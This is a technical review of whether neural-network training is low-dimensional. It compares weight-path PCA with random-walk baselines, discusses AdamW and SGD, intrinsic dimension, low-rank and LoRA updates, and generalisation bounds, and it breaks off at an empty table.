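Xu trained an 8-layer GPT-2-style model with 51 million weights on TinyStories, a set of simple synthetic stories. In a tenth of the training sequences, the model had to recall a value attached to a codeword seen earlier. Training ran for 10,000 AdamW steps with a weight decay of 0.5. The learning rate rose to 0.001 over the first 1,500 steps, then fell along a cosine curve. Xu saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and analysed the 3.1 million attention and feed-forward weights of each layer separately, without centring.

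The first component, which Xu calls the backbone, accounted for 78% to 81% of the squared displacement in every layer in both runs. Single gradients had a cosine similarity with this direction of about 0.01 in absolute value, whereas the change in the weights over 200 steps reached 0.20 to 0.34 early in training.

Xu explains this gap by the way AdamW combines gradients. Suppose the gradient of one weight has a small steady mean μ and a large random part with standard deviation σ. Momentum averages out some of the random part, which improves the ratio of signal to noise by a factor of

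$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}} = \sqrt{19} \approx 4.4 \qquad \text{for } \beta_1 = 0.9$$

If a weight's gradient has mean μ and standard deviation σ, Adam divides by roughly √(μ² + σ²), so the weight's average step is about μ/√(μ² + σ²) times the learning rate. Weights with consistent gradients therefore move further than weights with erratic ones. Over many steps, the consistent part of the accumulated update outgrows the erratic part.

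The last point follows from the steady-signal arithmetic earlier and doesn't depend on the optimiser. The momentum factor is less convincing because it applies to a single step, and over a long run momentum hardly changes the signal-to-noise ratio of the summed updates. Adam's division could matter more because it permanently changes how much each weight's gradient counts.

### A random walk also looks one-dimensional

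Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what this kind of analysis gives when there is nothing to find. Suppose each step is a random vector of length one, in a space with far more dimensions than there are steps. Any two steps are then almost exactly at right angles. The dot product of the displacement after i steps with the displacement after j steps is therefore the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of i and j. For three steps,

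$$X X^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 & 2 \\ 1 & 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The largest eigenvalue is about 5.05 and the eigenvalues sum to 6, so the first component accounts for 84% of the squared displacement. The path looks nearly straight because each checkpoint includes all the steps taken before it.

As the number of steps grows, the shares settle at

$$\rho_k = \frac{8}{\pi^2 (2k-1)^2} \;\;\text{(not centred)}, \qquad \rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2} \;\;\text{(centred)}$$

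Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein derive the centred formula, and the other follows from the same matrix without the centring step.

| Component | Not centred | Centred |
|---|---|---|
| First | 81% | 61% |
| Second | 9% | 15% |
| Third | 3% | 7% |
| First five together | 96% | 89% |

The result holds for almost any distribution of steps, as long as the steps spread over many more directions than there are steps. Momentum makes no difference in a long walk. But if the walk is pulled towards a minimum, it first moves away freely, then wanders at a roughly fixed distance from the minimum, and the components' shares of variance become more even. With a constant drift added, the first component follows the drift and the others behave as before.

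Xu's 78% to 81% is therefore what a random walk would give. The baseline is approximate, because his steps were not all the same size and weight decay pulled on the weights throughout. His other statistics can go through the same test, against a random walk observed at 50 equal intervals:

| Statistic | Xu's AdamW runs | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the first component | 78–81% | 81% |
| Cosine of an early 200-step change with the first component | 0.20–0.27 on average | 0.20 |
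| Cosine of a single gradient (or single step) with the first component | 0.008–0.012 | about 0.009 |
| Share of the final displacement along the first component | 68–72% | 82% |
| Average alignment of the first component in a window of 10 checkpoints with the overall one | 0.997–0.998 | about 0.87 |

The second and third rows explain the puzzle that led Xu to examine AdamW's internals. In a walk of N steps, an early step has a cosine of about √(2/N) with the first component. This is 0.20 if the steps are the 50 intervals and 0.014 if they are the 10,000 updates, for which the average over the run is 0.009. Longer stretches of a path line up better with its main direction because they contain more of it. The comparison is looser for single gradients, because Xu's may come from batches that the training run did not use. In that case, a cosine of 0.01 would indicate real drift, since two unrelated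 vectors with this many entries have an average cosine of only 0.00045.

### What goes beyond the random walk

Only the last row of the table shows a direction more stable than expected by chance. The main direction of a random walk keeps turning, especially early on, but the main direction in Xu's runs hardly moved.

But this figure is hard to reconcile with the row above it. About 30% of the final displacement's energy lay outside the backbone. Neighbouring checkpoints usually share most of their displacement, particularly late in training when the learning rate is low, so the part outside the backbone should have pulled the main direction of the last windows away from it. If that part stayed the same throughout a window, the alignment would be about 0.84. An average of 0.997 would require it to change almost completely every few checkpoints. The figure needs checking on another run before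 anyone relies on it.

Xu describes steady growth along the backbone, but in his signed measurements the 200-step changes point one way until about step 5,000 and the opposite way afterwards, so the weights moved out along this direction and then came partly back. Random steps would not produce this reversal either, because the first component of an uncentred random walk on average keeps growing to the end. The reversal came after Xu doubled the weight of the codeword task at step 4,000, which could be the cause.

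Weight decay must also account for some of the backbone. With Xu's settings, it removes about 93% of the random initial weights by the end of training, and this part of the motion is along a single fixed direction.

The evidence of a real drift is better in image models. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights, on ImageNet for 150,000 steps. The share of variance along each principal component of its path matched that of a random walk, except that the first component's share was much larger, especially at the end of training. A linear model trained on CIFAR-10 at first moved in a more consistent direction than a random walk, and later moved like a random walk pulled towards a minimum.

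Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, does include a random-walk baseline. Grokking is a jump in test accuracy that small models show on some arithmetic tasks long after they have memorised the training examples. Xu trained two-layer transformers with about 290,000 weights on six operations modulo 97 and ran a centred PCA on the path of each attention matrix. In the runs that generalised, the first component explained 68% to 83% of the variance, 5 to 20 standard deviations above the random-walk baseline.

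The number of standard deviations overstates the difference. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the shares hardly vary between random walks, so even a small excess is many standard deviations. Against the centred baseline of 61%, the excess is 7 to 22 percentage points. Weight decay probably accounts for part of it. With a decay coefficient of 1.0 and a learning rate of 0.001, weight decay removes 95% of the random initial weights in 3,000 steps, about the time these models took to generalise.

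The random-walk baseline also affects how to read Xu's earlier result that a few path directions can rebuild a trained model. Xu found that five components gave 93% to 99% of the final accuracy. However, the final checkpoint is one of the rows used to compute the components, and five components would capture 89% to 96% of the final displacement even in a random walk. The high accuracy shows that the network loses little accuracy without the rest of the displacement, but it does not show that training needed only five directions.

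In the grokking paper, Xu took the top 16 path directions from a first run and trained again, weakening the part of each gradient outside them. Weakening it by 75% delayed generalisation by 600 to 800 steps, whereas doing the same with 16 random directions had almost no effect. When he removed the outside part entirely, none of the 12 runs generalised, whichever set of directions he used. So generalisation depended on movement outside the top 16 directions, even though PCA summarises the path with one.

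*Trajectory Soup* (2026) averages checkpoints along each of several continuations of the same language-model training run, and finds that each continuation's averaged checkpoints vary along approximately one direction. Averaging removes much of the random motion before the measurement, so this result does not show that the original checkpoints lie on a line.

*Progressive Cramming* (2026) studies compressing text into a few tokens, but its baseline would also suit weights. The baseline is a random walk that takes steps of the same lengths as the real path, in shuffled order and random directions. For models of up to 1.7 billion weights, the real path needed 82% to 89% as many directions as the random walk to reach 99% of the variance. Most of its apparent low dimensionality was therefore a generic property of running sums.

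Plots of training paths need the same care. A random walk traces a cosine wave along each principal component, so plotting two components against each other gives a smooth curve with clear turning points. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) warns against interpreting such turning points as stages of learning without other evidence.

### Recent steps say little about the next ones

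If training moved steadily along a line, the latest change in the weights would predict the next. In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) tested this on Pythia language models with 70, 160 and 410 million weights, using checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. They compared each change with the change over the following five checkpoints, and checked whether the later change lay in the subspace spanned by the five most recent changes.

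The recent movement of whole weight matrices predicted little about their later movement. Small groups of weights were more predictable for a while, but the groups changed during training. Biases and normalisation weights, which are vectors rather than matrices, followed simpler paths. In the smallest Pythia model, successive changes in the weight matrices at times had the same sign less often than expected by chance, so the weights were partly undoing their recent movement.

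These results are evidence against the idea that training follows a narrow path, and a tendency to reverse direction would make the path less one-dimensional than a random walk. But they do not rule out a slow drift that is hidden in each short stretch, as in the earlier example of 500-step windows.

### Why SGD's path was straighter than AdamW's

Xu bases his argument that AdamW creates the backbone on control runs that used SGD with the same model, data and random initialization. He analysed steps 600 to 2,000 of each run, measuring displacement from step 600.

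| Optimiser | Learning rate | Weight decay | Final loss | First component | Components for 95% | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.001 | 0.5 | 1.59 | 61.5% | 9 | 113.7 |
| SGD | 0.001 | 0.5 | 8.12 | 100.0% | 1 | 40.2 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5.10 | 100.0% | 1 | 54.2 |

Xu writes that replacing AdamW with SGD eliminates the structure. By his own measure, the SGD runs had a perfect backbone, and what they lacked was movement in any other direction. AdamW's 61.5% is well below the 81% of an uncentred random walk. The learning rate was still rising for most of this window, but that would lower the baseline by only a few points, so the AdamW path turned more than independent steps would. (Nine components is also more than the seven displacements that 200-step checkpoints would give, so Xu must have saved these runs more often.)

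The SGD paths were straight because the weights were mostly shrinking. Xu clipped each gradient to a length of at most 1, and the learning rate never exceeded 0.001, so in the run without momentum, the gradients could have moved the weights a distance of at most 1.4 over 1,400 steps. The weights moved 40.2, so weight decay must have caused nearly all of the movement.

The size of the movement is also consistent with weight decay, which alone multiplies the weights by about 0.57 over this window. If the 25 million weights began with a standard deviation of 0.02, as is common for GPT-2, the weight vector had a length of about 100 at the start and 94 at step 600. Shrinking by 43% from there would move it about 40. In the momentum run, momentum multiplies the effect of each gradient by about ten, including the decay that this type of SGD adds to the gradient. The weights should therefore shrink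 to under 1% of their size at step 600, a movement of about 55, and Xu reports 54.2.

These runs are therefore an extreme example of how path dimension and rank can differ. Their paths are one-dimensional, but each matrix's change is close to a multiple of its weights at step 600, which were still mostly random and so had full rank. The runs provide almost no evidence about which directions SGD learns.

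Xu also tried to compare the optimisers at a similar loss. AdamW passed the SGD run's best loss of about 5.1 within its first 200 steps, so he used windows of three or four AdamW checkpoints from around that time. The first component held 69% to 82% in these windows, against about 98% for SGD with momentum. But a window of three checkpoints contains only two displacements, so the first component always holds at least half. The SGD run's weights had also almost stopped moving, shifting by just 0.26 between steps 2,000 and 2,400, probably because weight decay had left them very small. A useful control would need an SGD run that trains well, with weight decay weak enough that gradients cause most of the movement.

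ResNet-50 also performed worse when its training path was straighter. In *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, Singh, He and colleagues (2024) saved its weights after each of 90 passes over ImageNet and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of checkpoints. They compared the weights themselves rather than displacements from the starting weights, so their numbers are not comparable with Xu's.

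| Training | Average similarity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum and weight decay | 0.764 | about 76% |
| No momentum | 0.901 | 72.6% |
| No weight decay | 0.931 | 70.9% |
| Neither | 0.979 | 68.7% |

With both settings on, the angle between successive changes soon exceeded 90 degrees, so each pass partly reversed the one before. Removing weight decay made the path straighter here but less straight in Xu's SGD runs. Weight decay straightens the path when it is the main force acting on the weights, but when the gradients are strong, it makes them continually counteract its effect on the weights.

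### The claim that gradient descent happens in a tiny subspace

An older claim about low-dimensional training concerns the curvature of the loss around the current weights. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. For a network that sorts inputs into k classes, about k eigenvalues are usually much larger than the rest.

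*Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018) found that the gradient soon lies almost entirely in the space spanned by these k directions. The experiments trained small fully connected and convolutional networks and a ResNet-18 on ten-class image tasks. As a test that needs less computation, the paper uses the cosine similarity between the gradient g and Hg, where H is the Hessian. This similarity is high when g lies in the space of the steep directions and close to zero for a random vector. It was 0.86 to 0.99 in all the cases listed, including 0.89 for a network trained with Adam. The space spanned by the top ten directions also changed little after the first hundred or so steps, although single eigenvectors could rotate within it.

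They base the title's claim on the fact that, to first order, one step lowers the loss by η‖g‖². If nearly all of g lies in the top subspace, a step that uses only that part should lower the loss by nearly as much. A network with millions of weights could then be trained by moving in about ten directions.

Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) ran that experiment in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* They trained a small fully connected network on 5,000 handwritten digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a transformer on 1,000 sentences with two possible labels. Once over 95% of the gradient's length lay in the top subspace, on a running average, they switched to one of two altered versions of SGD. They recomputed the top subspace at every step, with one version keeping only the part of the step inside it and the other keeping only the part outside.

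Keeping only the top part of each step stopped the loss from falling, and the loss later rose slightly. Removing the top part let training go as well as ordinary SGD, even though this discarded most of each step. Nearly finished training does not explain these results, because the convolutional network had reached only about 53% accuracy at the switch and the transformer 69%.

Song and colleagues explain the result with a loss that has two weights:

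$$L(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1000\,x^2 + y^2)$$

The loss is a valley, steep in x and nearly flat in y. Each SGD step uses this loss with 100xy either added or subtracted as noise. At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the full gradient is (10, 0.5), so 99.9% of its length lies in the steep direction. But x is already near its best value. The noise keeps pushing x away from that value and the next gradients push it back, so these large steps cancel. The remaining progress is in y, where each step is tiny but consistent. An optimiser that can move only in x stops at the valley floor with y unchanged.

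The networks behaved as this model implies. When Song and colleagues switched from SGD to gradient descent on the full training set, which has no sampling noise, the gradient left the top subspace almost at once, and it returned when they switched back. Yet the two methods followed nearly the same path through weight space. The direction of a single gradient can therefore be mostly noise, and the path is what remains after the noise cancels.

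The same held for full-batch training at large learning rates, although there the gradient lies in the top subspace for a different reason. With momentum and Adam, training restricted to that subspace also stalled. Both methods mainly enlarge the part of the step outside the subspace, which may be one reason they train faster. Xu's finding that the backbone is almost at right angles to the direction of steepest curvature, with an overlap of 0.001, is consistent with these results.

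The experiments used small networks and datasets, and the transformer had only two classes to distinguish. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so a subspace with one direction per class would not be tiny.

Training can also work in other small subspaces. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) analyzes the derivative of the final weights with respect to the initial ones. Some directions amplify a small change in the starting weights, some damp it, and a third group, which the paper calls the bulk, leaves it almost unchanged. Confining SGD to about 750 amplifying directions, or to about 1,000 damping ones, did little harm to the final test loss, but SGD made no progress when confined to the bulk. Song and colleagues use "bulk" differently, to mean all directions outside the steepest ones of the loss, and most of the learning happens in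 their bulk.

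## What does low rank imply for the intrinsic dimension of training?

Low-rank weight updates imply very little about the intrinsic dimension of training, and a low intrinsic dimension does not imply low-rank updates. A problem whose best update has rank one can need a random subspace of half a million dimensions. A few hundred parameters in a random subspace can also be enough to fine-tune a model, even though the update of every weight matrix has almost full rank.

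### Training in a random subspace

In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, the random starting weights θ₀ stay frozen, and so does a random matrix P with one row per weight and d columns of length one. Training changes only a vector z of d numbers, which starts at zero:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P z$$

The researchers raise the dimension d until the network reaches 90% of the performance of ordinary training. They chose 90% because the dimension needed to match ordinary training exactly varied widely with tiny changes in accuracy.

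In a toy problem, 1,000 weights are split into ten groups of 100, and the loss only requires the first group to add up to 1, the second to 2, and so on. These are ten equations, so a random subspace with ten adjustable numbers can solve them and one with nine almost never can. The method therefore measures an intrinsic dimension of 10, while the solutions form a 990-dimensional space.

| Task | Network | Weights | Intrinsic dimension |
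|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | Fully connected | 562 | 4 |
| Handwritten digits | Convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| Handwritten digits | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| Ten-class pictures (CIFAR-10) | Convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| Ten-class pictures (CIFAR-10) | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| Digits with random labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| Thousand-class pictures (ImageNet) | Convolutional | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 |

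Network size hardly affected the intrinsic dimension. Across 20 fully connected networks trained on the digits, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24 and the intrinsic dimension by a factor of 1.33. The task mattered far more, and for ImageNet the intrinsic dimension exceeded 40% of the number of weights.

### Fine-tuning needs far fewer dimensions

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method to pretrained models, with the pretrained weights as θ₀. For RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million weights, a dense P with 1,000 columns would take 1.42 terabytes, so they used a structured random transform that computes Pz without storing P. In their better version, some of the d numbers scale the update of each layer.

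The experiments used two tasks, MRPC and QQP. In MRPC, the model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases, and it has about 3,700 training examples. QQP is the same task for pairs of questions and has about 363,000.

| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

The often-quoted figure of 200 parameters is for RoBERTa-Large on MRPC. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch, measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps, and found that it fell throughout pretraining. Among published models, larger ones tended to need fewer dimensions, although those models also differed in their pretraining.

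A model can reach 90% of the full fine-tuning score with much less than 90% of the gain from training the encoder. *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (Zhang, Liu and Shao, 2023) reports later runs in which RoBERTa-Base scored 89.3% on MRPC after full fine-tuning and 68.4% with its encoder layers frozen. Ninety percent of the full score is 80.4%, which requires only 57% of the gain over the frozen-encoder model. On QQP, the frozen-encoder model scored 82.8%, which is above 90% of the full 91.7%. That model still trained its embeddings and classifier, so it is not a zero-dimensional baseline, but a small intrinsic dimension on such tasks partly reflects how little the encoder had to change.

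### Recent measurements and training from scratch

Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, trained a small vision transformer with 1.8 million weights from random initialization on 10,000 images. Half of the reparameterized runs came close to the training loss of an ordinary run at a dimension of about 400 to 600 for CIFAR-10 and 3,100 to 3,300 for CIFAR-100, depending on the type of random map.

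Those numbers look tiny, but the ordinary runs reached only 35.6% and 14.3% accuracy. Better training raised the reference model's accuracy substantially, and the saved data did not allow a new measurement against the stricter target.

The measured intrinsic dimension can depend heavily on how well the reference model was trained. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 11.2 million weights, needed about 6,000 dimensions when the reference was weakly trained, but no dimension in the original test range was enough when the reference was better trained. In a separate comparison with both methods carefully tuned, training in a random subspace of 1,048,576 dimensions (9.4% of the weights) matched ordinary training, with 90.3% accuracy against 90.0%.

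The measured dimension depends on the whole training procedure, including the optimiser, and not only on the loss. In a small convolutional network, SGD with momentum needed 1.6 to 2 times as many dimensions as AdamW to reach the same loss, but in a small fully connected network the two needed the same number.

The main evidence for language models trained from scratch is *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023), which pretrained the 124-million-weight GPT-2 with its update confined to a random subspace. The model's loss on new text was 13.85 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for ordinary training and 15.62 for random guessing. Lotfi and colleagues chose the subspace size that gave the best theoretical guarantee, not the lowest loss, so larger subspaces could do better. Still, nothing here suggests that pretraining a language model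 has an intrinsic dimension in the hundreds or thousands. No one has published a clean measurement, by the original method, for fine-tuning a current model with billions of weights. The recent language-model result from Cheng and colleagues, about 1,800 to 2,600 dimensions, is for a BERT with 4.4 million weights, of which 413,000 could change.

### A 200-dimensional subspace gives updates of almost full rank

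Within one weight matrix, a random subspace produces the update

$$\Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{d} z_i P_i$$

where each P_i is a fixed random matrix of the same shape as W. Suppose W is 768 by 768 and d is 200. Training can choose any z, so it might seem able to find a combination with low rank. A count of conditions shows that it can't.

An m by n matrix has rank r or less only if its entries satisfy (m − r)(n − r) independent conditions. A random d-dimensional subspace contains a nonzero matrix of that kind only if d exceeds the number of conditions. For a 768 by 768 matrix, rank 753 or less imposes 15 × 15 = 225 conditions, so every nonzero update in a random 200-dimensional subspace has rank at least 754.

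The update isn't approximately low-rank either. If the entries of each P_i have a standard deviation of one and z has length one, the squared Frobenius norm of ΔW is about 768². By random-matrix theory, its largest singular value is at most roughly √768 + √768 + √200 ≈ 70 for any z. Every update in the subspace therefore has a stable rank of at least about 120, compared with 192 for pure noise and at most 8 for a rank-eight update.

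*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* makes the opposite inference. This 2026 paper treats intrinsic dimension as the size of one particular subspace in which fine-tuning happens, and argues that low-rank updates cover this subspace cheaply. But the random-subspace method does not identify any such subspace. A different random P would work about as well, and two random subspaces of 200 dimensions in a space of millions have practically nothing in common. (The paper also assigns to RoBERTa-Base the MRPC figure that Aghajanyan and colleagues measured for RoBERTa-Large.)

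### Low-rank updates still have many free numbers

An m by n matrix of rank r is a product of an m by r matrix and an r by n matrix, which together have r(m + n) entries. Some of this freedom is redundant, because one can multiply the first factor by any invertible r by r matrix and the second by its inverse without changing the product. That removes r² numbers, so the set of rank-r matrices has dimension

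$$r\,(m + n - r)$$

For a 768 by 768 matrix and r = 8, this is 8 × 1,528 = 12,224. That is a small fraction of the full matrix's 589,824 entries, but far more than 200 free dimensions. RoBERTa-Base has twelve layers, each with four attention matrices of this size and two feed-forward matrices of 768 by 3,072. Rank-eight updates to all of them have about 1.3 million free dimensions, and rank-one updates have about 166,000. The intrinsic dimension measured for the same model on MRPC was 896. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, *How Low Can You Go* (2026) puts rank-one LoRA at about 2.5 million trained parameters.

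These counts describe how many low-rank updates exist, and a particular task may need only a small part of that freedom. A task can also have a rank-one solution that random subspaces almost never come near. Take a 768 by 768 matrix with a loss that is simply the squared distance to a rank-one target:

$$L(\Delta W) = \| \Delta W - u v^\top \|^2$$

The only perfect solution has rank one, and rank-one LoRA can represent it exactly with 1,536 numbers. But a random subspace of dimension d captures, on average, a fraction d/D of the target's squared norm, where D = 589,824 is the number of weights. Reducing the loss by 90% therefore takes a random subspace of about 0.9 × 589,824 ≈ 531,000 dimensions.

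The difference lies in how many directions the loss cares about. In the toy problem with ten sums, 990 directions are flat, so a random subspace has a huge set of solutions to hit. In the rank-one problem every direction is equally steep and there is a single point to hit. For a loss that is quadratic around its minimum, Cheng and colleagues give a conservative estimate, equivalent to an earlier one by Larsen and others:

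$$d \approx \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i R^2}{\lambda_i R^2 + 2\epsilon}$$

Here λᵢ is the curvature of the loss along direction i, R is the distance from the start to the minimum, and ε is the accepted excess loss. A steep direction adds nearly one to the sum, and a flat direction adds nearly nothing. The rank of the solution does not appear in the formula. In the rank-one example, the formula gives 91% of all directions, close to the exact value of 90%.

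Cheng and colleagues also derived a sharper formula that uses the direction from the starting point to the minimum. It predicted the required dimension within 1% for quadratic approximations of the losses of small trained networks. But for the small convolutional network, starting from random weights, gradient-based training needed 3,072 to 6,144 dimensions, while the quadratic approximation needed 431. The two tests define success differently, so the gap is only a rough measure of the approximation's error.

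### Subspaces found afterwards and subspaces chosen beforehand

Zhang, Liu and Shao tested subspaces that, unlike random ones, can be found only after training. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa normally, saved a checkpoint after each pass over the data, and extracted the main directions in which each encoder layer's weights had moved. Then they retrained from the pretrained weights, adjusting only 32 numbers per layer along those directions (64 for the largest task). The table gives average scores over eight language-understanding tasks. In every row, the embeddings and the classifier were trained without restriction.

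| What could change in each encoder layer | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 82.1 | 85.4 |
| Nothing | 69.8 | 57.0 |
| 32 random directions | 72.5 | 71.1 |
| 32 directions from a finished run on the same task | 81.2 | 84.4 |
| 8 random directions | 70.8 | 60.0 |
| 7 directions from runs on the seven other tasks | 76.5 | 75.6 |
| 8 directions from runs on all eight tasks | 82.5 | 85.8 |

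Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning happens in tiny subspaces. But, as with the path directions that Xu extracted, the subspace contains the finished run's solution or comes very close to it, so the second run only has to recover that solution. In the last row, for example, eight directions were enough when one of them came from a checkpoint trained on the task itself, and removing that direction lowered RoBERTa's score by ten points.

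The directions from runs on other tasks are the more interesting evidence, because they are available before training on the new task. They beat random directions by 6 points for BERT and 16 for RoBERTa, so fine-tuning runs on different tasks share some useful directions. Seven of these directions still fell well short of full fine-tuning.

The pretrained weights themselves are another source of directions. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced TinyLoRA, which builds every matrix's update from the strongest singular directions of its pretrained weights:

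$$\Delta W = U \Sigma \Big( \sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i \Big) V^\top$$

U, Σ and V hold the top two singular directions and values of W₀, the P_i are fixed random 2 by 2 matrices, and training changes only the numbers v_i. All the model's matrices can share the same v, so the whole update can have as few as one trainable parameter. Every ΔW has rank at most two. The update has both low rank and low dimension because the method imposes both.

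Training the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 on mathematics with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised its average score over six benchmarks from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 trained parameters, 53.2 with 196, and 55.2 with full fine-tuning. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters, as Aghajanyan and colleagues had also found. Supervised fine-tuning did much worse than reinforcement learning with this few parameters. With 120, it reached 84% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against 95% for reinforcement learning.

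The number 13 is not the intrinsic dimension of mathematical reasoning, because the model could already reason mathematically before this training. Morris and colleagues suggest that the training may mostly change the model's style, for example by making it write longer answers. The directions are also far from random, since they depend on what the model learned in pretraining.

### Why random directions are enough for fine-tuning

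One explanation treats fine-tuning as a kernel method, a kind of learning that uses the training examples only through a table of similarities between them. Suppose the model's output for an input x is a single score f(x), such as how much more likely "paraphrase" is than "not a paraphrase". If the weights change only a little, the score changes almost linearly:

$$f(x;\theta_0 + \Delta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + g_x \cdot \Delta$$

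where g_x is the gradient of the score at the pretrained weights. Gradient descent then moves the scores in a way that depends on the examples' gradients only through their dot products, the kernel K(x, x′) = g_x · g_x′.

In a random subspace, Δ is Pz and the gradient for z is Pᵀg_x, so the kernel becomes

$$K_P(x,x') = g_x^\top P P^\top g_{x'}$$

If the entries of P are independent with variance 1/d, the average of K_P over random draws of P is exactly K. For two gradients at right angles, the typical error is 1/√d of the product of their lengths, or about 7% at d = 200. This error does not depend on the number of weights, so a model with 355 million weights needs no larger subspace than one with a million if their kernels are equally easy to approximate. This agrees with the finding that extra weights hardly raise the intrinsic dimension.

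The argument does not imply that 200 dimensions are enough for every task. MRPC has about 3,700 training examples and K_P has rank at most 200, so training in the subspace cannot fit an arbitrary set of labels. Such training works when the correct labels mostly follow the few strongest patterns in the kernel. Random labels do not follow them, so memorising random labels takes many more dimensions. Pretraining probably arranges the gradients so that the labels of ordinary language tasks do follow these patterns, which would explain why the intrinsic dimension falls as pretraining continues.

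In the same linear approximation, let g be the shortest update that makes the required change to the scores. The corresponding update in the subspace is PPᵀg, and its cosine similarity with g is about √(d/D). For RoBERTa-Large and d = 200, this is 0.0007, so the two updates are almost orthogonal although they change the scores in nearly the same way. A successful run in a random subspace is therefore no evidence about the singular values that unrestricted fine-tuning would produce.

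The subspace update is also about √(D/d) ≈ 1,300 times longer than g, so it would break the assumption of small changes unless g is extremely short. The kernel argument is weaker still for training from scratch, where the gradients change greatly as the network learns. The poor result for GPT-2 is what one would expect if that change matters.

### Short descriptions and generalisation

A network trained in a random subspace has a short description: the random seeds that generate θ₀ and P, and the d trained numbers. Short descriptions lead to guarantees about performance on new data. If C is the number of bits needed to specify the trained model, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

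$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{C \ln 2 + 2 \ln C + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where m is the number of independent training examples. Few models have short descriptions, so it is unlikely that one of them fits the data well by luck. Anything the description takes for granted, such as the pretrained weights, must not depend on the training examples.

Aghajanyan and colleagues measured an intrinsic dimension of 774 for RoBERTa-Large on QQP. At 32 bits per number, C is about 24,800 bits, and with 363,000 examples the penalty is 15 percentage points. On MRPC, the intrinsic dimension is 207 and C is only 6,600 bits, but with 3,700 examples the penalty is 79 points, which makes the guarantee useless. Storing each number in fewer bits would reduce both penalties.

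Subspaces extracted from a finished run don't qualify because their directions depend on the training data, so the description has to include them. Storing 32 directions for one BERT layer takes 227 million numbers.

A low-rank update can still take too many bits to describe to give a useful generalization guarantee. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) could not get a useful guarantee for the 4-billion-weight Qwen3.5 with rank-one LoRA, however coarsely they rounded its numbers. They succeeded with TinyLoRA by training a teacher with rank-64 LoRA, training a TinyLoRA student to imitate it, and rounding the student's numbers to five possible values. For mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9% to 51% above the untrained model's and 6% to 11% below the student's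 measured accuracy. In the first three domains, the size of the guarantee's penalty for description length implies a description of roughly 6,000 bits. The guarantee covers only new problems from the same source as the training problems.

Lotfi and colleagues confined the factors of LoRA updates to a random subspace during pretraining, which limits both the rank of each ΔW and the total number of trained parameters.

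| GPT-2 from scratch | Bits per token on new text | Guaranteed bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Random subspace only | 13.85 | 14.59 |
| LoRA only | 11.21 | 13.09 |
| LoRA within a random subspace | 10.53 | 12.12 |
| Ordinary training | 4.35 | 70.76 |

The guarantee for ordinary training is worthless because it is no better than random guessing, which takes 15.62 bits, even though ordinary training produced by far the best model. The combined method gave the best guarantee, but its text was often ungrammatical.

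## Can a model be trained, or an update trimmed, to low rank without loss?

The singular values of an update measure its size along each singular direction, but not how much each direction matters to the model's performance. Researchers can test whether a few directions are enough by restricting training to a few from the start, or by training normally and then deleting the weak ones. Restricted training, as in LoRA, only shows whether some good low-rank solution exists, while deleting directions tests the update that unrestricted training produced.

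### Training GPT-2 with a rank that grows

In InRank, Zhao and colleagues write each weight matrix as W₀ + UV, keep the random start W₀ frozen, and train only the thin matrices U and V:

1. Compute the gradient at the random start, and set U and V to tiny multiples of its strongest singular directions, with a starting rank of two.
2. Train U and V.
3. Decompose UV, and raise the rank until the explained ratio reaches 0.9.
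4. Fill the new columns of U and the new rows of V with small random numbers, and return to step 2.

Because repeated decompositions take a lot of computation and the rank grew mostly early in training, Zhao and colleagues ran InRank for only the first of 100 passes over WikiText-103. They then merged W₀ + UV into one matrix, kept its strongest directions, and trained the result as a product of two thin matrices for the rest of the run.

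| Model | Perplexity, unrestricted | Perplexity, InRank | Average rank | Weights in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
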